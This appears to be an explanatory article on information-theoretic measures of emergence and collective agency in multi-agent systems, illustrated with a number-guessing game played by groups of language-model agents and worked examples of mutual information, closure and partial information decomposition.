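# Measuring emergence and agency in multi-agent systems

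## The question and the information theory it needs

A multi-agent system is a set of agents (animals, people, robots or computer programs) whose actions affect one another. Some of these systems seem to be more than a collection of individuals. For example, an ant colony can move to a new nest, and a team of programs can finish a job even though no single program had the whole job. Researchers in information theory, biology, philosophy and AI have proposed measures for two properties that such cases suggest, emergence and collective agency. Emergence means, roughly, that a group has properties its members lack individually. A collective agent is a group whose joint behaviour is well described as that of one agent pursuing goals.

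A small experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) illustrates the kind of data these measures use. Groups of ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, played a guessing game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had devised for people. In each round, every agent privately picks a whole number from 0 to 50. A program compares the sum of the ten numbers with a hidden target, and the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They cannot talk to each other or see each other's guesses, and they do not know the size of the group. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes the same game among its six test games.

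Suppose the target sum is 203, and all ten agents run the same search, halving the remaining range after each piece of feedback. They all guess 25 (sum 250, too high), then 12 (120, too low), then 18, 21, 19 and 20. They are then stuck, because the sum is 200 if everyone picks 20 and 210 if everyone picks 21, and no whole number lies between 20 and 21. To hit 203 with these two numbers, three agents must pick 21 while seven pick 20, but nobody has told any agent which to pick. Riedl notes that groups of people reliably get past this by settling into complementary roles.

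Reaching a total of 203 is alone poor evidence that the ten language models acted as one agent. Ten agents guessing at random would reach it about once in two hundred rounds. One member could also be responsible for the group's success, if nine agents kept guessing 20 while the tenth searched until it reached 23.

### Three questions

"Acting as one" runs together three claims that need different tests.

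Tests for joint structure compare what the agents' states reveal together about the future with what each reveals alone. Ten separate searches recorded side by side would have no joint structure, however clever each search was. Riedl's question, whether the group is a mere aggregate or an integrated collective, is about joint structure. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, go further and require synergy, which is information that parts carry jointly and no part carries alone, for any behaviour to be called emergent.

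*Is there a boundary around the agents?* The ten language models are the obvious candidate for a unit. But they influence one another only through the program that adds up their guesses, so perhaps the unit includes that program too. When nine of the agents are frozen, the unit may be just the tenth.

*Does the whole act for goals?* The usual starting point is the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced with a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An observer taking this stance treats the system as having beliefs and goals, works out what it would be rational for the system to do, and predicts that it will do that. The stance is justified only where it gives predictive power that nobody had without it, which is why Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), refuses to count a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is. For the guessing group, the test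 is whether "it is trying to make the sum 203" predicts the next round better than a model of ten separate searchers.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Ten thermostats in ten sealed rooms, all set to 20°C, are easy to predict as a single agent whose goal is to keep every room at 20°C, yet they have no joint structure. A soap bubble has a sharp boundary but no goals. Riedl warns against inferring minds from joint structure, since this kind of synergy also occurs in simple contagion processes and among agents that follow basic reinforcement learning.

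### Entropy and mutual information

The tests for joint structure, and some of those for boundaries, build on a few quantities from information theory. We can introduce them with two agents, A and B, each of which plays either "low" or "high" in each round. This example is more realistic than it looks, because Riedl's main analysis also sorts each agent's guesses into two bins.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

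H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Entropy is measured in bits, and a bit can be thought of as a yes/no question. An agent that plays low and high equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, because one question settles what it played. The entropy of a variable with two outcomes of probability p and 1 − p is usually written h(p). An agent that plays high nine times in ten has an entropy of h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, which is lower because an observer who always guesses "high" is seldom wrong. An agent that always plays the same move has an entropy of zero.

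Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

Mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and is symmetric in the two variables. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) gives an example with two linked coins, which can stand for two agents, A and B, that each play low or high. Both play low with probability 0.4, both play high with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1. Each agent's move has 1 bit of entropy on its own, like a fair coin. Once B's move is known, A's move matches it with probability 0.8, which leaves h(0.2) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

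We can learn little from a figure like 0.278 bits about how the agents interact. Timme and Lapish stress that it measures how strongly two variables are related but is not a model of the relation. If B mismatched A with probability 0.8 instead of matching it, the result would still be 0.278 bits. This matters for groups because imitation and compensation can produce the same number.

Most measures of emergence apply mutual information across time. Time-delayed mutual information is the mutual information between a system's state now and its state ℓ steps later:

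I(X_t ; X_{t+ℓ}).

Suppose an agent plays either low or high, repeating its last move with probability 0.9 and switching with probability 0.1. Over a long run it plays both equally often, so its next move has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing its current move cuts that to h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the current move carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the next one. Two steps ahead, the agent makes the same move with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the current move carries only 0.320 bits about that later move. At three steps it carries 0.198 bits. Because the result depends on the chosen delay, a score reported without its delay means little.

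An agent that switches with probability 0.9 also scores 0.531 bits at one step. High scores can therefore be misleading in the guessing game. If the sum of a group of identical searchers alternates between too low and too high every round, the sign of the error in one round carries a full bit about its sign in the next, but the group never wins.

### Conditioning on a third variable

Now suppose that A and B never affect each other, but both react to the same feedback. The feedback is "too high" or "too low" with equal probability, and each agent independently does what the feedback suggests with probability 0.9. They make the same move with probability 0.82, so the mutual information between their moves is 0.320 bits. An investigator who recorded only the moves might well take this for coordination.

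Conditional mutual information is the tool for such cases. It is the mutual information between X and Y that remains once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

With the feedback as Z, the 0.320 bits vanish. Once the feedback is known, B's move says nothing further about A's.

Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose A and B choose their moves by independent coin flips, and M records whether the moves match. The mutual information between the moves is zero, but it rises to 1 bit when conditioned on M, because A's move and M together determine B's move. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) attributes decreases under conditioning to redundancy, which is information that Y and Z both provide about X, and increases to synergy, which is information that they provide only jointly. The two effects can occur in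 the same data and partly cancel, which is one reason why separating redundancy from synergy requires further methods.

That machinery starts from the chain rule, which splits the information that two sources carry about a target Y:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).

In the matching example, with M as the target, A's move contributes 0 bits and B's move contributes 1 bit once A's is known. If B's move is considered first, it contributes 0 bits and A's contributes 1, so the bit cannot be attributed to either agent alone.

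The same quantities can locate a dependence as well as detect it. In one pair of agents, each agent repeats its own last move with probability 0.9. In another pair, each copies its partner's last move with probability 0.9. In both pairs, all four combinations of moves are equally common over a long run.

| Information at a delay of one round (bits) | Each repeats itself | Each copies its partner |
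|---|---|---|
| A's move about A's next move | 0.531 | 0 |
| B's move about A's next move | 0 | 0.531 |
| The pair's state about the pair's next state | 1.062 | 1.062 |

The two pairs are equally predictable as wholes, even though the agents in the first pair don't interact and those in the second influence each other. High time-delayed mutual information for a group is therefore not evidence of joint structure until it has been compared with what the parts predict separately.

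This comparison is easy with two agents but requires too much data with ten. Ten agents with two moves each have 1,024 joint states, so a table of every current state against every next state has more than a million cells. Timme and Lapish report an informal rule of thumb of more than ten observations per possible state. Filling the table would therefore take more than ten million rounds, far more than any guessing game lasts. This is why practical measures often use pairs of agents, or compare single agents with one summary of the group.

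### Observing and intervening

Everything so far concerns prediction from a record. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish this from causation with two questions. How much does knowing the state of a source help to predict a destination? How much does changing the state of the source change the destination? The second question calls for an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside instead of waiting for it to take that value. Interventions are commonly written do(x), a notation due to Judea Pearl.

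The shared-feedback example shows one way the answers can differ. A's move carries 0.320 bits of information about B's move in the same round, but if an experimenter forces A to play high, B's move in that round does not change.

Transfer entropy can also understate causal influence. It is the conditional mutual information between a source's state and a destination's next state, given the destination's own past. Lizier and Prokopenko studied a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that all update at once by a fixed rule, each from its own state and its two neighbours' states. Under the rule they chose, much of the row settles into a background pattern that repeats every four steps. There, a cell's past already predicts its next state, so knowing the neighbour's state adds almost nothing. Yet imposing a different state on the neighbour would change what the cell does next. For influence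 moving one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, while its interventional counterpart averaged 0.523 bits.

*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) uses an even simpler case, a logic gate, to explain why observed frequencies mislead about causes. The equivalent agent always repeats its last move and happened to start with "high". It plays "high" forever, so its entropy is zero, which makes its time-delayed mutual information zero as well. But if we set its move to low and high equally often, each setting fixes the next move exactly, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. Hoel's theory of emergence therefore treats all of a system's states as equally likely starting points, whatever the system does when left alone.

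Where nobody can intervene, an analyst can reweight recorded data as if all past states had been equally common. *Flickering Emergences* describes this as a statistical approximation of an experiment, but no reweighting can show what follows a state that never occurred. Researchers can intervene more easily in groups of language models than in groups of fish. They can overwrite one agent's guess before the program adds it up, or edit the history that an agent reads, and run the round again. Riedl's emergence scores are observational and do not use such interventions, and he claims no causal direction for them beyond the order of events in time. He did randomize the agents' instructions, but that tests how an instruction affects a group, not how one agent's guess affects another agent.

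### Micro and macro variables

Micro variables are the recorded states of the individual parts. In Riedl's analysis, each agent's micro variable is its guess minus an equal share of the target. With a target of 203 and ten agents, a guess of 25 becomes 25 − 20.3 = +4.7. A macro variable is a quantity computed from all the parts together. Riedl mainly uses the group's error, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. If X_t is the list of all ten micro variables in round t, the macro variable is V_t = f(X_t) for some rule f.

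Many micro states share one macro state. Three agents at 21 and seven at 20 give an error of zero, and there are 120 ways to choose the three. Every other combination that sums to 203 gives the same error. A rule that merges many micro states into fewer macro states is a coarse-graining. Temperature is the familiar example, and Hoel uses it to argue that the macro level can matter for causes. In principle, the positions and speeds of all the particles in a room predict what a thermostat will read. But a reading of 20°C required only the room's temperature, not that exact arrangement of particles, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

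There is a catch that any claim of emergence has to face. Because V_t is computed from X_t, it cannot contain information that X_t lacks. For any future quantity Y,

I(V_t ; Y) ≤ I(X_t ; Y).

Someone who knows all ten guesses and the target can calculate the group's error, so they can predict at least as well as someone who knows only the error. The whole therefore cannot predict more than the complete micro state, but it can predict more than the parts taken one at a time or in small subsets. This does not rule out Hoel's causal claim, because he compares the two levels after setting each level's own states equally often, and the inequality does not cover comparisons between different sets of interventions.

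## Choosing the parts, the macro variable and the timescale

Before computing any of these quantities, an investigator has to represent the group as a table of numbers, with a column for each part and a row for each time step. Two tables made from the same events can give different answers. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, so researchers have to justify their choices and check how much the result depends on them.

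### Parts and records

The parts are less obvious in a group of language models than in a school of fish. Riedl's ten guessers all ran on GPT-4.1, so counting models would give only one part. His parts are ten conversations, each with its own history of guesses and feedback.

In other systems, conversations, roles and processes don't correspond one to one. A coding team might start a new conversation each morning to fill its "reviewer" role, or have an agent that keeps most of its memory in a file it reads and writes through a tool. Treating the role as the part combines conversations that may share only a prompt into one record. If each conversation is a part instead, the memory file is outside the agent.

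The choice of parts can create or remove synergy. Suppose a model and a tool it calls each have a setting that is on half the time, independently of the other, and a program runs a job only when the two settings match. As in the earlier matching example, neither setting alone carries any information about the outcome, so if the model and the tool count as two parts, the 1 bit they carry together is all synergy. If we analyze the same log but count the model and the tool as one part, that part carries the whole bit alone and there is no synergy.

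The investigator also decides what to record. Actions such as guesses are the easiest, because they take few values. Text messages almost never repeat exactly, so the investigator has to reduce them to labels ("agrees", "objects") or to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings keep more detail than labels, but they may make agents running on the same model look alike because those agents phrase things similarly.

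Even plain guesses lose detail when Riedl sorts them into two bins, because a guess slightly above the dividing line and one far above it both become "high". He used only two because estimates of information from short records come out too high, and more bins make this worse.

### The time lag

Riedl used a lag of one round, which suits a game where groups tend to swing between too high and too low. Changing the lag can reverse a finding. In the pair whose members copy each other's last move with probability 0.9, A's move carries information about B's next move but none about A's own next move. Over two rounds, B copies A and then A copies B, so A's move carries 0.320 bits about A's own move two rounds later and none about B's. If only every second round were analyzed, the agents would appear to repeat their own moves without interacting.

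Many agent systems in use do not run in rounds. One agent may wait an hour for a tool while the others exchange messages every few seconds, so measuring over a lag of one message is different from measuring over a lag of one minute.

### The macro variable

To check his results for the group's error, Riedl also tried the first principal component, the weighted sum of the guesses that varies most. Most methods require some choice of macro variable. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues write in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) that Hoel's method needs a coarse-graining, either set beforehand or found by maximising his causal measure, and that Rosas and co-workers' practical test needs a macro variable given beforehand.

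The choice of coarse-graining can affect whether a system is judged emergent. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) reduced two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each. Three measures of cohesion all rose in one network and all fell in the other. They conclude that a claim of emergence has to state both the coarse-graining and the property that it improves. Searching for the best coarse-graining only partly removes this dependence, because someone still has to choose the property used to judge which is best.

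### Informational closure

One way to judge a macro variable is to ask whether it can be followed on its own. It meets the condition of informational closure if someone who tracks only the macro variable can predict it as well as someone who tracks every part. Write V for its present value, V′ for its next value and X for the present states of all the parts. The one-step version, which *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) calls weak informational closure, is

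I(V′;X|V) = 0.

Because X determines V, the left-hand side equals I(X;V′) − I(V;V′). This is the predictive information an observer loses by keeping V and discarding the parts.

Two agents each play high or low, and V is the number playing high. Under a first rule, one randomly chosen agent flips a coin each round to decide its next move, while the other repeats its last move. If V is 1, the next V is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, whichever agent is playing high. If V is 0 or 2, it already reveals both moves. Knowing the individual moves therefore doesn't improve a prediction of the next V made from the current V.

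Under a different rule, A flips a coin every round and B copies A's last move. If V is 1 and A played high, B will play high next and the count will be 1 or 2. If B played high instead, the count will be 0 or 1. An observer who sees only V = 1 has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about V′, and learning who played high cuts this to 1 bit. V is 1 half the time, so the average leak is 0.25 bits.

But this leak shrinks toward zero as the observer remembers more rounds, halving with each extra one. If the count was 0 last round and is 1 now, for example, A must be playing high, because B has just copied a low move. Under a third rule, where A repeats its last move with probability 0.9 and B flips a coin every round, no amount of history removes the leak.

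| Rule | Leak given V's present value (bits) | Leak given V's whole past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, picked at random, flips a coin; the other repeats | 0 | 0 |
| A flips a coin; B copies A's last move | 0.25 | 0 |
| A repeats with probability 0.9; B flips a coin | 0.133 | 0.075 |

How much of the past to include is therefore also a choice. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the strictest version, which includes the whole past and requires equally good predictions over every future horizon.

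### Dynamical independence

The last column of the table shows the transfer entropy from the parts to the macro variable, which Barnett and Seth (2021) call dynamical dependence in *Dynamical independence*. A macro variable is dynamically independent when its dynamical dependence is zero. If the group has an environment, Barnett and Seth also condition the transfer entropy on the environment's history.

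Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy, whose average position and total momentum can be predicted perfectly from their own values, without data on individual stars. Predicting a macro variable chosen at random would almost certainly require that data. Perfect independence from the parts is rare in complex systems, so Barnett and Seth also count near-independence as informative, and they search for such variables instead of testing only those already proposed. For systems that a linear model describes, the search covers all weighted sums of the parts. In a simulated system of nine variables, 100 searches at each scale found a perfectly independent two-dimensional macro variable nested inside a six-dimensional one. At five dimensions, the searches found only nearly independent variables.

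On recorded data, the investigator fits a model and infers independence if a statistical test detects no dependence. This is weak evidence when the log is short, because the test can miss dependence that exists. Almost any macro variable could pass the test on data from a guessing game of 15 rounds.

A more basic limitation is that independence does not require the macro variable to predict itself well. Pure noise can pass the test, as Barnett and Seth show with a two-variable example. Ten clones that always make the same guess also pass, because the group's error then reveals every guess. Passing the test is not evidence of synergy, and it counts against emergence under Seth's earlier measure, G-emergence, which rises with the information that flows from the parts to the macro variable. For any macro variable computed from the parts, G-emergence equals dynamical dependence, which the newer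 definition requires to be zero.

### Computational closure

Rosas and colleagues then ask what a self-contained level computes. They take software as their model, where the result of adding a and b depends on the values of a and b, regardless of how individual electrons in the chip move.

A process's causal states are classes of its possible pasts, with two pasts in the same class if they give the same forecast of the future. The causal states and the transitions between them form a small machine, called an ε-machine, that can generate the process. A macro variable is computationally closed when its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the parts' ε-machine, so that every causal state of the parts falls inside a single causal state of the macro variable.

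Under the first rule in the table, the two agents have four causal states, one for each combination of moves. The count has three causal states because the two mixed combinations merge into one. The full state of the pair carries 0.5 bits of information about its next state, and the count carries 0.25 bits about its own next value, so half of the predictable activity occurs at the level of the count.

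For macro variables computed from the present state of the parts, Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. Computational closure alone can break down when something pushes the system away from its usual mix of states, which matters to anyone planning an intervention. They also prove that informational closure is equivalent to a causal version, in which every intervention that changes the macro variable can be made at the macro level. The causal interpretation holds only if the recorded states of the parts are complete, and a log of guesses omits most of what is in a language model's conversation.

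Looking at the machines also helps identify trivial cases. Under the third rule, B's coin flips are informationally closed, but their machine has only one state, as does the machine of a macro variable that never changes.

Symmetries can help find closed variables without a blind search. Swapping A and B, for example, leaves the first rule unchanged. Rosas (2025) proves in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* that such symmetries produce informationally closed macro variables. He trained simulated networks of 400 neurons on rotated and reflected letters. Macro variables derived from the symmetries predicted their own values 250 steps ahead much better than random coarse-grainings of the same size did.

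This suggests using the number of agents at each guess as the macro variable for the guessing game. That variable is closed if the ten agents have identical prompts and each one's next guess depends only on its last guess and the feedback. The group's error may not be closed, because many different sets of guesses have the same sum. Giving the agents different personas breaks the symmetry between them, so the number at each guess may no longer be closed.

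### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency itself depends on choices like these. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions requires a commitment from the observer.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame chosen by the observer. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt, and each condition depends on the frame. The boundary can go in several places. A person using a stick may or may not include the stick, and a learning program may or may not include its random-number generator. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the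 causal model. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts. Because a system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, agency depends on the frame too. The argument is philosophical and comes without a formal proof.

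*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the example of a demon that opens and closes a door between two chambers of gas, letting molecules pass only to the left. An observer who leaves the demon out of the system sees the gas reliably end up on the left from any starting point, as if it had a goal. If the observer includes the demon and its memory, the system's entropy stays constant, and by Samengo's criterion the goal disappears.

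The natural reply is that frames make predictions that can fail. In Samengo's example, the model of a gas that "wants" to shrink becomes less accurate if the demon doesn't work on weekends. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to select frames.

Interventions make the test harder to pass. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as parts of the experimental specification, then randomises interventions so that differences in response can be interpreted causally. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a system's observations when it is given the system's action, then replaces that input with zero and checks whether the model's errors grow. The second step changes the model's input but not the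 action itself, so a mere correlation could pass it.

In the guessing game, an experimenter could wait until the group reaches its target and then secretly add five to one agent's guess. If the group works as one agent correcting its total, the other nine should soon lower their combined guesses by about five. Nine identical searchers would all move by the same amount, so their total could fall by nine or eighteen but not by five.

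Tests like this can rule out a bad frame, but they may leave more than one. Treating the person and the stick as one agent might predict outcomes as well as treating the person alone as the agent, and somebody still has to decide which outcomes are worth predicting. So Abel and colleagues seem right that a claim of agency needs a stated frame, but "arbitrary" is too strong because evidence can count against a choice of frame.

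### What to fix in advance

An investigator who tries many tables and reports the one with the highest score has learned little. The safeguard is to write down the following before computing anything:

- the parts, including what happens to the record when an agent restarts, changes role or calls a tool
- what the log records about each part, and the rule for sorting it into bins
- the lag, in rounds, messages or seconds, and how much of the past the analysis uses
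- the macro variable and the reason for it (if a search found it, the score should come from data that the search did not use)
- what counts as environment, such as the hidden target and the feedback
- where each record starts and stops, since Riedl's games ended at success and so varied in length
- the alternatives to run as checks, and a commitment to report them all. Riedl's included three bins instead of two, and only the first 10 or 15 rounds instead of the whole game.

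## Measuring synergy among the agents

Mutual information measures how much information two agents' moves carry together about a target, such as the sign of the group's error in the next round, and how much each move carries alone. It does not separate synergy, the information available only from the two moves together, from the information that both moves duplicate. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to separate them.

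### Three equations, four unknowns

For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, PID divides the total information into four amounts, known as atoms:

- R, the redundant information, which either source can supply by itself
- U₁, the unique information that only X₁ supplies
- U₂, the unique information that only X₂ supplies
- S, the synergy, which requires both sources.

Whatever X₁ carries alone is either also available from X₂ or unique to X₁, and the same goes for X₂. This gives three equations:

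I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

An investigator can estimate all three left-hand sides from data, but there are four unknowns on the right. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

So ordinary information theory determines the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the amount of either. If we add 0.1 bits to both R and S and take 0.1 bits from each of U₁ and U₂, all three equations still hold. PID therefore needs one more rule. Most authors supply a redundancy function, which calculates R from the probabilities, and the equations then give the other three atoms.

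The answer is clear in two extreme cases, as long as no atom can be negative. In the first, exclusive-or, agents A and B each choose a move by an independent coin flip, and Y records whether the moves differ. As in the earlier matching example, each move alone carries 0 bits about Y and the pair carries 1 bit, so R, U₁ and U₂ are zero and the synergy S is 1 bit. In the second, A flips a coin, B copies A's move, and Y is that move. Each agent alone carries 1 bit and so does the pair, so R exceeds S by 1 bit. R cannot exceed the 1 bit that each agent carries, so R is 1 bit and the other atoms are zero.

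*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) derives general bounds from the same reasoning. With non-negative atoms, R is at most the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), and at least I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y). The synergy is therefore also bounded above and below, and the redundancy function determines where in that range it falls.

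### Choosing a redundancy function

An example from Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, leaves plenty of room for disagreement about the amount of synergy. A hidden bit T and a coin C are independent, and each is equally likely to be low or high. Agent A plays high if at least one of them is high, and agent B plays high only if both are. When the agents make the same move, T must match it. But half the time A plays high and B plays low, which gives no information about T. The two moves together therefore carry 0.5 bits about T, while each carries 0.311 bits alone. Redundancy has to exceed synergy by 0.123 bits, but the synergy can be anything from 0 to 0.189 bits.

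Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, I_min, considers the values of the target one at a time. The specific information that source Xᵢ provides about the value y is

I(Xᵢ;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂[ p(y|x) / p(y) ],

with the sum running over the values x of the source. I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts for each y, and averages:

I_min = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y=y).

When T is low, A's move provides 0.208 bits of specific information and B's provides 0.415. When T is high, the two figures swap, so I_min is 0.208 bits. I_min treats two agents that provide the same amount of information about an outcome as providing the same information.

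Minimum mutual information, a function due to Adam Barrett, is simpler:

R = min[ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) ].

Minimum mutual information assumes that the less informative agent provides no unique information. Barrett designed it for Gaussian variables, whose values follow a bell curve. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, note that for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target it gives the same answer as several other functions, which helped make it popular. On other data, these functions can give different answers. Minimum mutual information always gives the largest synergy compatible with non-negative atoms.

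Nils Bertschinger and co-authors start from unique information instead. They assume that it depends only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. Their calculation considers every joint distribution Q that preserves the observed relation between X₁ and Y and the one between X₂ and Y, and takes

U₁ = min_Q I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂).

The idea, which comes from decision theory, is that X₁ has unique information if seeing X₁ is more useful than seeing X₂ for some bet on Y. In Gutknecht's example only one distribution qualifies, because each value of T fixes one agent's move. A's unique information is then I(A;T|B) = 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

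| Redundancy function | Redundant (bits) | Unique to each agent (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Bertschinger and co-authors | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0 |

So the same two agents have no synergy, some synergy or the most that the equations allow, depending on the function.

Measures of synergy disagree even when two agents, A and B, flip independent coins and the target is a record of both results. Each agent carries 1 bit about the record, and together they carry 2. I_min and minimum mutual information both give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Malte Harder and colleagues objected that A reveals only the first half of the record and B only the second, so they have no information in common. The measure of Bertschinger and co-authors fits this intuition, giving 1 bit of unique information for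 each agent and no redundancy or synergy. The independent identity property requires independent sources to have zero redundancy about a record of both. This matters for groups because the target is often the agents' joint next state, and if a redundancy function lacks the property, the resulting synergy can be positive even for agents that never interact.

Liardi and colleagues report complaints that the measure of Bertschinger and co-authors overestimates redundancy by introducing correlations between the sources that are not in the data. The measure also works only for two sources.

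### Three or more agents

With three agents, one agent alone may provide information that the other two provide only together. PID has a separate atom for each such pattern, and labels it with the smallest groups that can provide the information. For example, {1}{23} labels information available from agent 1 alone and from agents 2 and 3 together, but not from agent 2 or agent 3 alone. No group in a label can contain another, because anything available from agent 1 is also available from agents 1 and 2 together.

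These labels form a lattice, which orders the atoms by how easy the information is to get. One label is below another if every group in the higher label contains a group from the lower one. The bottom label, {1}{2}{3}, is for information that any single agent can supply, and the top label, {123}, is for information that takes all three. Each atom equals the redundancy for its label minus the sum of all the atoms below it. The total information that agent 1 carries by itself is the sum of five atoms: {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {1}{23} and {1}.

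The lattice grows rapidly with the number of sources. For n sources there are 2ⁿ − 1 equations, while the number of atoms is the nth Dedekind number (a sequence from combinatorics) minus two.

| Agents | Equations | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |
| 10 | 1,023 | more than 10⁷⁵ |

A full decomposition for ten agents has at least 2²⁵² − 1 atoms. There are 252 ways to pick five agents out of ten, and any non-empty collection of those five-agent groups is a valid label for an atom. Fully decomposing a ten-agent guessing game is therefore infeasible.

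Analyzing pairs avoids the problem but can miss synergy in larger groups. Suppose three agents each flip a fair coin to choose between playing high and low, and the target is whether an odd number play high. The three agents together carry 1 bit about the target, while every pair carries 0. Another option is to merge atoms. Liardi and colleagues describe a "backbone" lattice that collapses the atoms into a single ranked chain. They also describe a measure, based on this lattice, of how well information is preserved when parts of the system are removed.

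### O-information

The O-information, which Fernando Rosas and others introduced in 2019, gives up on separate atoms and measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σⱼ [ H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ) ],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except Xⱼ. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does. There is no target, because the formula treats all variables alike.

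If three agents always make the same move, chosen by a coin flip, then the trio, each pair and each agent all have an entropy of 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 bit. If two agents instead flip independent coins and the third plays the exclusive-or of the results, the trio and each pair have 2 bits of entropy and each agent has 1, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit. With three variables, Ω equals R − S from PID, with any two variables as sources and the third as target. This difference can be computed without a redundancy function, so O-information does not depend on the disputed choice of which one to use.

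It also takes far less computation, since ten agents require 21 entropies instead of more than 10⁷⁵ atoms. It still needs a lot of data, because one of those entropies is the joint entropy of all ten agents. Even with only two moves per agent, estimating that entropy would take more than 10,000 rounds by Timme and Lapish's rule of thumb. Assuming a model, such as a Gaussian distribution, reduces this requirement, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how well the model fits.

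The main drawback is that opposite effects cancel. In a group of six agents, suppose three copy one another and the other three form an exclusive-or trio, with no connection between the trios. The first trio contributes +1 bit and the second −1 bit, so Ω is zero. Six agents flipping independent coins also score zero. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a group lacks structure, and a group with a strongly positive score can still contain a small subgroup with a lot of synergy. Computing Ω separately for subgroups can reveal this, although the number of subgroups also grows quickly with the number of agents.

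### Properties that cannot all hold

Liardi and colleagues compared 19 PID measures on 20 properties that researchers have wanted such measures to have. Bertschinger and co-authors' measure has the most, with 16. No measure can have all 20, because some of the properties contradict one another.

The best-known contradiction, which Johannes Rauh and colleagues published in 2014, involves three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each play high or low based on independent coin flips, and agent 3 plays high exactly when their moves differ. The target is a record of all three moves. Any two moves determine the third, so the record contains only 2 bits, and each agent's move alone provides 1 bit about it.

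Any two of the agents move independently, so by the independent identity property they have zero redundancy about a record of their two moves. The third move follows from the other two, so this record is equivalent to a record of all three moves, and the two agents must also have zero redundancy about the full record. Agent 1's bit is therefore not available from agent 2 alone or from agent 3 alone. Agents 2 and 3 together determine all three moves, so agent 1's bit belongs to the atom {1}{23}. By the same argument, {2}{13} and {3}{12} each contain 1 bit. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, but only 2 bits are available.

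Matthias and colleagues attribute the contradiction to three assumptions: non-negative atoms, independent identity, and re-encoding invariance, which means that relabelling a variable's values leaves the atoms unchanged. They prove that with three or more sources, any two of these assumptions can hold together, but all three cannot. In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) attribute the contradiction to overcounting, because the three moves obey a single joint constraint that the sum counts once for each agent. Subtracting the surplus restores consistency when the target is the three sources themselves, but they show that no such correction works in general.

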